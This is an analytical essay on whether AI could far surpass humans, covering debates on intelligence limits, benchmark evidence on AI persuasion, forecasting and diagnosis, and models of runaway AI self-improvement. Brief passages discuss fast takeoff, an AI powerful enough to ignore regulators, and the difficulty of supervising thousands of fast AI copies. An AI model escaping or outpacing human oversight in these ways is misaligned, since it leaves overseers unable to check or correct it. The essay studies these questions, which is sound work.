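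The bound doesn't show where people are on the scale. Hutter doubts that they are already near the top, but he can't rule it out.

### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some predictions stay out of reach because small errors grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, the useful length of a forecast is roughly

forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

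If errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by only about 20 days. Nobody can extend it far beyond this by being cleverer, and each extra day takes more effort than the one before. The same limit applies to people, though, and plenty of valuable work, such as writing software, doesn't depend on predicting chaotic systems.

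Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gives a broader argument for shrinking returns. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists need colliders. Kelly thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

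Experiments take time. If a ten-year drug project includes two years of thinking, instant thinking saves at most those two years unless the experiments change. But a better scientist can also choose better experiments and learn more from old ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and predicted the structures of some 200 million others. It still needed those measurements, so intelligence replaced many experiments but not all of them.

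### Kelly and Chollet against general superintelligence

Kelly also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we don't consider squirrels smarter than people. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, each with a limit, and that designers must trade one off against another. Since temperature, space and speed are all finite, he expects intelligence to be finite too, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum.

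We could be near the limit of intelligence, but Kelly's comparison gives no reason to think so. A limit can be very far away. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and light is about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Kelly's point about dimensions is stronger, because it means machines may pass people at different times in different skills. But a machine doesn't need to beat people at everything to have a large lead in science or war.

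François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that general intelligence does not exist. He based this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that much of our intelligence lies in our surroundings, since children who grow up without human culture never develop normal abilities.

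Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The theorem averages over worlds with no order in them, and we don't live in such a world. Suppose an unfair coin has landed heads M times and tails N times. A simple rule from the eighteenth century puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

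(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a 67% chance of heads. It is more general than a fixed guess because it works for a coin with any bias. But if the results keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule can do no better than predict a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss. People are therefore more general than the rule, and a mind that noticed subtler patterns would be more general than people.

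This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't show how useful the subtler patterns would be. Yudkowsky's reply about culture relies on AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program. Human masters of Go learn from centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed those masters after three days of playing against itself. The example is impressive, but Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear winner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that progress may stall in subjects where answers are harder to check.

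### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but they expect it to far outperform people at only a few practical tasks. It already does so at chess, which they attribute to its speed. In many other tasks, they think people already do almost as well as possible and chance causes most of the remaining errors.

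A forecast of an election shows what they mean. If a candidate has a true chance p of winning and a forecaster says f, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an error of 0.22. Almost all of the error is luck, so even a perfect mind gains very little over the second forecaster. However, the true chance depends on what the forecaster can find out. If better polling shows that the candidate has a 95% chance, the minimum error falls to about 0.05.

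Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, because human power has always come from tools.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to show how baffling a superior intelligence could be. Somebody from 1517 who saw the design of one would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. The example also fits Chollet's view, because people in 2017 had the same kind of brain as people in 1517 but had more knowledge and better tools.

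*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. It helps to ask whether the best people could match the machine's winning results with enough time, helpers and reference books. If so, the machine is only faster, cheaper or broader. Otherwise, the ceiling is higher than human ability. Hutter warns that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, but some results come close to separating them.

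### Games and mathematics

Game engines give the clearest evidence that any ceiling on intelligence lies above human level. Speed explains only part of their advantage. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, Stockfish was examining about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero must have judged positions much better. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a chess network that played fast online games at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. But it had learned from Stockfish's judgements, and the strongest programs still search far more positions than a person can.

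People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, with great rewards for the best players, and were still well short of the best possible play. They improved once they could learn from programs that beat them, so they hadn't reached even the limit of human play.

Mathematics is a stronger test than games because the problems matter outside the contest and human experts have already tried them. A proof is also either valid or not, so luck plays no part in the scoring. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he withdrew that doubt in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) because they now solve important open problems in mathematics.

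When AI proves something that specialists had failed to prove for decades, it has gone beyond what the whole profession had achieved, but people might still have found the proof with another fifty years of work. Some AI discoveries clearly depend on trying huge numbers of ideas. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and keeps the ones that perform best in tests, found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method until then, dating from 1969, needed 49. A patient enough person could in principle have done the same search.

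The mathematical results therefore show that human achievement was not near the limit, but they are weaker evidence that human ability is not near it either. The distinction matters little to anyone who just needs a proof.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated it again after an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

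| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about a different topic. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

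Most of the AI's lead came from the amount of information it gave. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

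This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that people are close to the limit, at least for short messages between strangers. The test may slightly understate what AI can do at that length, because the AI was instructed to provide information, which suits long messages. AI still has a practical advantage in speed, since no debater can write 300 good words in a second.

The self-interest part of their prediction remains mostly untested. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly and the sums are small. The effects on opinions also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to an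 undetectable 0.4.

### Forecasting

AI has caught up with expert forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Period | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
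| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

A different benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July 2026 Scott Alexander announced the arrival of machine superforecasters in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. (Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predictions.) The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, was more cautious. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, and that the results fit parity better than a machine lead.

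Even parity is open to dispute. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, though teams do better. It also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its own human baseline is becoming less reliable. The Metaculus result is better evidence of parity, because the professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

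Market prices may be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy on many questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasts on ForecastBench with the market prices the forecasters had seen. After correction for the number of tests, no AI system or group of superforecasters had clearly beaten those prices. Good Judgment replies that its forecasters have repeatedly beaten markets on American interest rates. If so, there is still some room for improvement.

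The forecasting results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they also fit a steadily improving technology that happens to be level with people in 2026, as chess programs once were. If bots stay level with people at forecasting for several years while improving at other tasks, the case for a limit near human level will be much stronger. A growing lead over people would show that there is no such limit.

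### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

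The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The answers to the journal's cases were known because the patients' own doctors had eventually worked them out. Human medicine as a whole had therefore already solved close to 100% of them, so the test could not have shown whether the system had a higher ceiling.

The result shows breadth of knowledge. No single doctor knows every rare disease, and access to reference materials alone raised the doctors' score by more than half. A system that knew every specialty well could be extremely valuable to a patient without being cleverer than a good specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) cautions that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and mentions a planned hospital study. An earlier study by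 researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center also found that an AI model diagnosed better than doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

### Speed, copies and coordination

Even if no mind could be much cleverer than the best human, machines could still have a large lead in speed. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI wrote more than 500 times as many words per second as the elite debaters. A machine that thought as well as a top scientist but 50 times as fast would do a year's thinking in about a week.

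Machines are also easy to copy. A human expert takes decades to train, while Hutter expects an artificial mind to be as cheap to copy as any other software, apart from the memory and computing power needed to run it. A thousand copies at 50 times human speed would do 50,000 years of human thinking in a year. On a problem they could divide among themselves, such as checking possible drug molecules by computer, they could far outpace any human institution.

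More copies help much less when they all work on the same question. If each makes errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n answers has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the answers of a thousand copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the variance by only 20%, because the copies mostly make the same mistakes. Adding weaker members can make a group perform worse. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots alone. Hutter likewise sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

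The benefits of speed also have limits. If an agent becomes faster and the world around it doesn't, it has more time to think about each observation but gets no more observations. A fast machine would gain most in mathematics and programming, where it can test its ideas immediately, and much less in medicine, where it has to wait for patients to recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can use these machines too, so people with AI would hold the lead. This is true only while people add something to what the machines can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. Supervising a thousand fast copies of an AI would be harder still, because they would produce 50,000 hours of work every hour, and a supervisor would have to slow them down or let most of it through unread.

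## Whether new methods or self-improving AI would cause a jump

Machines could gradually become far more capable than people. Forecasters who expect a sudden jump mostly think it would come either from a new paradigm, meaning a basic method far better than today's language models, or from AI systems becoming good enough at AI research to speed up their own development.

### A better method found by a small group

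In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail that a new method would cause a jump. He doubts that language models will ever carry out a large project alone, such as building a company from nothing to a billion dollars in annual revenue. People can do this, so some learning method can. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses such a method. He also thinks the method is fairly simple, because the brain's design fits in a small genome and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does.

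His estimates are extreme, though none of them depends on AI improving itself. He expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022, so one gaming graphics card might be enough. He thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence (AI that is much better and faster than people in practically every field) would take at most about 30 person-years of work and two years on the calendar, and that both could be close to zero.

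In Byrnes's account, the gap is so short because few people would pay attention to a brain-like system until it did something that language models couldn't. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. By the time people noticed it, Byrnes thinks, it would be almost finished. Aircraft similarly improved for years before 1919 without affecting the Atlantic record.

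Christiano's usual objection to such stories is that somebody in a crowded and profitable field would already have found a method that much better. Byrnes agrees that such oversights are rare when a lot of money is at stake, but he offers some counterexamples: wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became famous in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these are weak. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, and physicists built a chain reaction only four years after discovering fission.

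The Riemann hypothesis is a better example. This famous problem in mathematics was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote, although it was more than 160 years old and carried a million-dollar prize. Fame and money therefore don't guarantee a quick discovery. But a learning method can work badly before it works well, unlike a proof, which is worth little until it is complete.

Critics of Byrnes think a weak version of the new method would come first, and that companies would combine it with language models, which would smooth the change. Companies also have far more computing power than a gaming card provides. If the method worked at all, somebody with a huge data centre could probably get it to automate much of AI research more than a year before it became efficient enough for a home computer.

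The history of Go programs has evidence for both sides. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours, with less than three times as much computing. But researchers had needed many years to get Go programs through the human range of skill by other methods.

Much of the disagreement is about whether parts of the brain's method would be useful separately. One critic argued that they must be, because evolution builds things in small steps that each help a little. Another participant replied that people who copy a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing useful until the last piece was in place. Nobody can settle this without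 knowing the brain's method. The history of technology mostly counts against Byrnes's view, though the atomic bomb was the kind of exception he describes.

### How soon a new method might arrive

Scott Alexander thinks that even people who believe AI needs a new method should take seriously the chance that it will come soon. In Astral Codex Ten, he applies Lindy's Law to past breakthroughs as well as to trends. The transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning is sixteen. The chance of another advance of the same size reaches 25% after a third of that time:

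9 ÷ 3 = 3 years, and 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 years

He treats these as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The rule is as crude here as it is for trends, but it shows that AI could need a breakthrough without being decades away.

Part of Alexander's argument counts against his expectation that a new method would continue the old trend. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he says companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so they could train a promising method with enormous computing power right away. If it used that power much better than transformers do, AI's ability would leap past the old trend.

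Going by Epoch AI's figures, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 made the trend steeper without a large jump in level. But reasoning models are still language models with extra training, so they were a much smaller change than the one Byrnes has in mind.

### What researchers working on alternatives expect

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several well-known researchers who have left the largest AI companies to build something other than a bigger language model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, which learn to predict how actions change their surroundings. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, raised a similar sum for systems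 that learn by trial and error without imitating people. Yuan Cao, also formerly of Google DeepMind, compares a language model to a net that has small holes however densely you weave it, and he wants to add explicit concepts and rules.

So far the results are modest. AMI Labs has no plans to earn revenue, and Silver's company has no product. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Cao's company says its system came up with a strong, flexible and light material modelled on a butterfly's wing, but Transformer got a similar result from an ordinary language model.

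Like early cars, these methods are visible to everyone and still worse than what they might replace. This fits smooth progress better than it fits Byrnes's forecast. But he expects the decisive work to come from researchers publishing small experiments, so the slow start of a few rich companies doesn't refute him.

Other leading researchers are less sure that anything is missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that AI still needs one or two big ideas. Language models might find those ideas themselves. Adam Marblestone, who used to work at DeepMind, thinks this is possible but unlikely soon, because going beyond the current paradigm will be hard for them. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, a new method could come from AI improving itself.

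### Whether self-improvement fizzles or runs away

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about self-improvement in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces Yudkowsky's view to an older argument about computer chips. Human engineers doubled transistor density about every year and a half. A mind a million times as fast as theirs would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it would still need a year and a half to develop the next generation of chips. The past rate of progress depended on the engineers' intelligence, so it needn't hold once a different intelligence does the work.

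Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, so progress will already be very fast when AI no longer needs human help. He therefore predicted that the world economy will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even so, he gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it with little warning.

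In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't take off so gradually. A nuclear chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and runs away at 1.001. He accepted that a mediocre self-improving AI would come before a strong one, but perhaps only by a month, or even an hour.

He also rejected the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect. He pointed out that no earlier currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. Economic figures might also give no warning, because regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years but couldn't hold back a system powerful enough to ignore them.

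Alexander mostly sided with Christiano. He noted that interns can do much of a laboratory's work while a professor solves the problems they can't, so some levels of ability are clearly enough to contribute to research but not to do all of it. A jump would require AI to help a little, then bring no further benefit as it improved, and then suddenly do everything.

Events since then have mostly favoured Christiano on this point. OpenAI's Codex was already helping programmers in 2021, and five years later AI speeds up research considerably but has not taken it over, which is a long time for it to be mediocre at self-improvement. Yudkowsky did better on the one question they found to bet on. He gave AI a somewhat higher chance than Christiano did of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that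 July. This is slight evidence that he was right about the speed of progress, but we can infer little from it about whether progress jumps.

Gradual automation can still end steeply. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks almost instantly, and people move to the tasks that remain. Research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast:

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
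| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of research tasks only doubles the pace of research, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. So if AI takes over tasks at an even rate, most of the acceleration comes near the end. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expects, though weaker AI does speed up research first, as Christiano says.

### A model of the feedback loop

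In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens after AI takes over all research on AI software. They assume the number of chips stays fixed, so any progress has to come from better programs and training methods.

Their model depends on one number, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, AI's capability doubles r times. One doubling of capability therefore needs total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing that work has become twice as productive, so the time needed changes by a factor of

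2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 1.2, the factor is 0.89, and each doubling takes 11% less time. The table shows how long AI would take to reach various levels if the first doubling took a month:

| Gain in capability | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 8 times | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.7 months |
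| 32 times | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 million times | 91 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |

Even with r at 0.7, AI would improve about thirtyfold within a year before progress became very slow. With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 9.2 months, which can't happen because r must fall towards zero as AI approaches the best its hardware can do.

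The runaway case has no break in its trend. The same rule holds in the eighth month as in the first, and capability follows the smooth curve

capability = (1 − t ÷ 9.2)^(−6)

where t is the time in months and capability starts at 1. This is a relative of the hyperbola that world output has roughly followed. It wouldn't even count as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. Eth and Davidson put present progress at around six doublings a year, so a million-fold gain would normally take about three years and four months. Getting it in just over eight months would put AI only about 2.6 years ahead of trend. People who lived through those eight months would probably still call it a jump.

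Yudkowsky is right that there is a threshold, at r = 1 in this model, but crossing it makes little immediate difference. Ten doublings take 10.3 months if r is 0.99 and 9.7 months if r is 1.01. In a bomb, a difference that small decides the outcome before anyone can react, but when each doubling takes about a month, researchers would have time to check whether the doublings were getting faster.

### Estimates of r

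Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect these figures, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of planning) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for trial-and-error learning | 1.6 |
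| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, for comparison | about 5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, with a plausible range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust upwards because the estimate leaves out improvements developers make after training and doesn't fully count new abilities. Correcting for each of these might double r. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, but they are very uncertain.

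The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Epoch AI measured research effort in image recognition by counting paper authors, who vary greatly in ability and contribution. It also measured the systems' training efficiency, while the model depends on how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments are reasonable, but they are guesses, and without them some of the evidence is compatible with a fizzle.

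### Computing power and experiments

Over the years these estimates cover, researchers also got far more computing power. They need it to test ideas, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while computing power stayed the same, progress could be much slower than these estimates imply.

Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour multiplied by computing. Doubling the labour then raises output by only 41%, and each doubling of capability takes

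2^(1/r − ½)

times as long as the last. The threshold for a runaway moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With r at 1.4, the figure for image recognition, doublings would become 16% longer each time instead of 18% shorter.

Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some ideas may work only at full size, in which case experiments on small models would be a poor guide.

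Training a new model can also take months. If each run takes three months, a company can train only four successive generations a year, however quickly its AI finds improvements. The company could use its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but then less of those gains would go toward making the models more capable.

Learning methods can probably still improve a lot. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while companies were already using close to 10²⁶ to train their largest models in early 2025. Machines that learned as efficiently as people would therefore need about a hundredth of the computation, though the estimate for the brain is very rough. The number of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed, since companies keep buying more, and this makes a runaway more likely than the model implies.

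### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that research had become less productive in nearly every field it examined. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Sceptics of runaway self-improvement often cite this finding.

The finding doesn't settle the matter, because r can be well above 1 while research productivity falls. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, which makes r roughly 5. If chips had designed better chips without human help, the 18-fold fall in research productivity would not have stopped a runaway. In the American economy as a whole, productivity grew by less than 2% a year while research effort grew by more than 4%, so r was below one half. AI software could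 resemble either case, and most direct estimates of its r fall between the two.

The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this work in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is extraordinary to claim machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth, and that supporters of the claim have offered too little evidence for it. He expects bottlenecks, because the slowest-improving part of the process will eventually hold up the rest. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

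Bottlenecks must eventually end the acceleration, but the argument doesn't establish when. If the part of the work that is hardest to speed up takes 5% of the total time at first, research can still become about 20 times as fast before that part limits it. The argument about steady gains depends on the measure, because each equal rise in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The model also allows for poor returns, because it measures AI's capability by how much research AI can do. If more computing power or better software adds little useful ability, r will be low.

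Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because nobody has measured r for AI that does its own research, and the estimates from human research fall on both sides of the threshold. The model's result depends heavily on this uncertain number, so it can show that a runaway is possible but not that it is likely.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2026 researchers began to measure the feedback directly. The best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees.

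*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

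Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

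Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to supply half of it and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, tripling its output takes nine times as much labour.
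3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps. The third step raises her rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate, but staff reports are weak evidence. In May METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and said it had found in its own research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

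In a July note (METR, 2026), the METR researcher Thomas Kwa guessed that overall progress would double when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, a lower figure than Cotra's. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree. The gap between the two figures shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions about experiments and diminishing returns.

Kwa also explains why a large increase in code needn't mean a similar increase in research. AI may use twice as many lines as a person for the same job, or write a lot of code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. Researchers may also produce useless code because they enjoy it. And if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the amount of research.

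In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in its published counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

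A second OpenAI report, in November, gave success rates for coding agents working without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists them:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly but unevenly. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on the agents.

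Cotra says a naive extrapolation of METR's result implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But one measurement of the speed-up can't be used to tell whether r is above or below 1, because either case could produce a twofold speed-up in October 2026. If the speed-up keeps rising through 2027 without much faster growth in computing power, that will be good evidence of a runaway. If it stays near twofold while AI does a growing share of the work, diminishing returns are probably cancelling the extra help from AI.

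Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

METR's result doesn't rule out their view. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. At OpenAI, people still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If that work took a tenth of all research effort before automation, and AI never learned to do it well, research could become at most ten times as fast.
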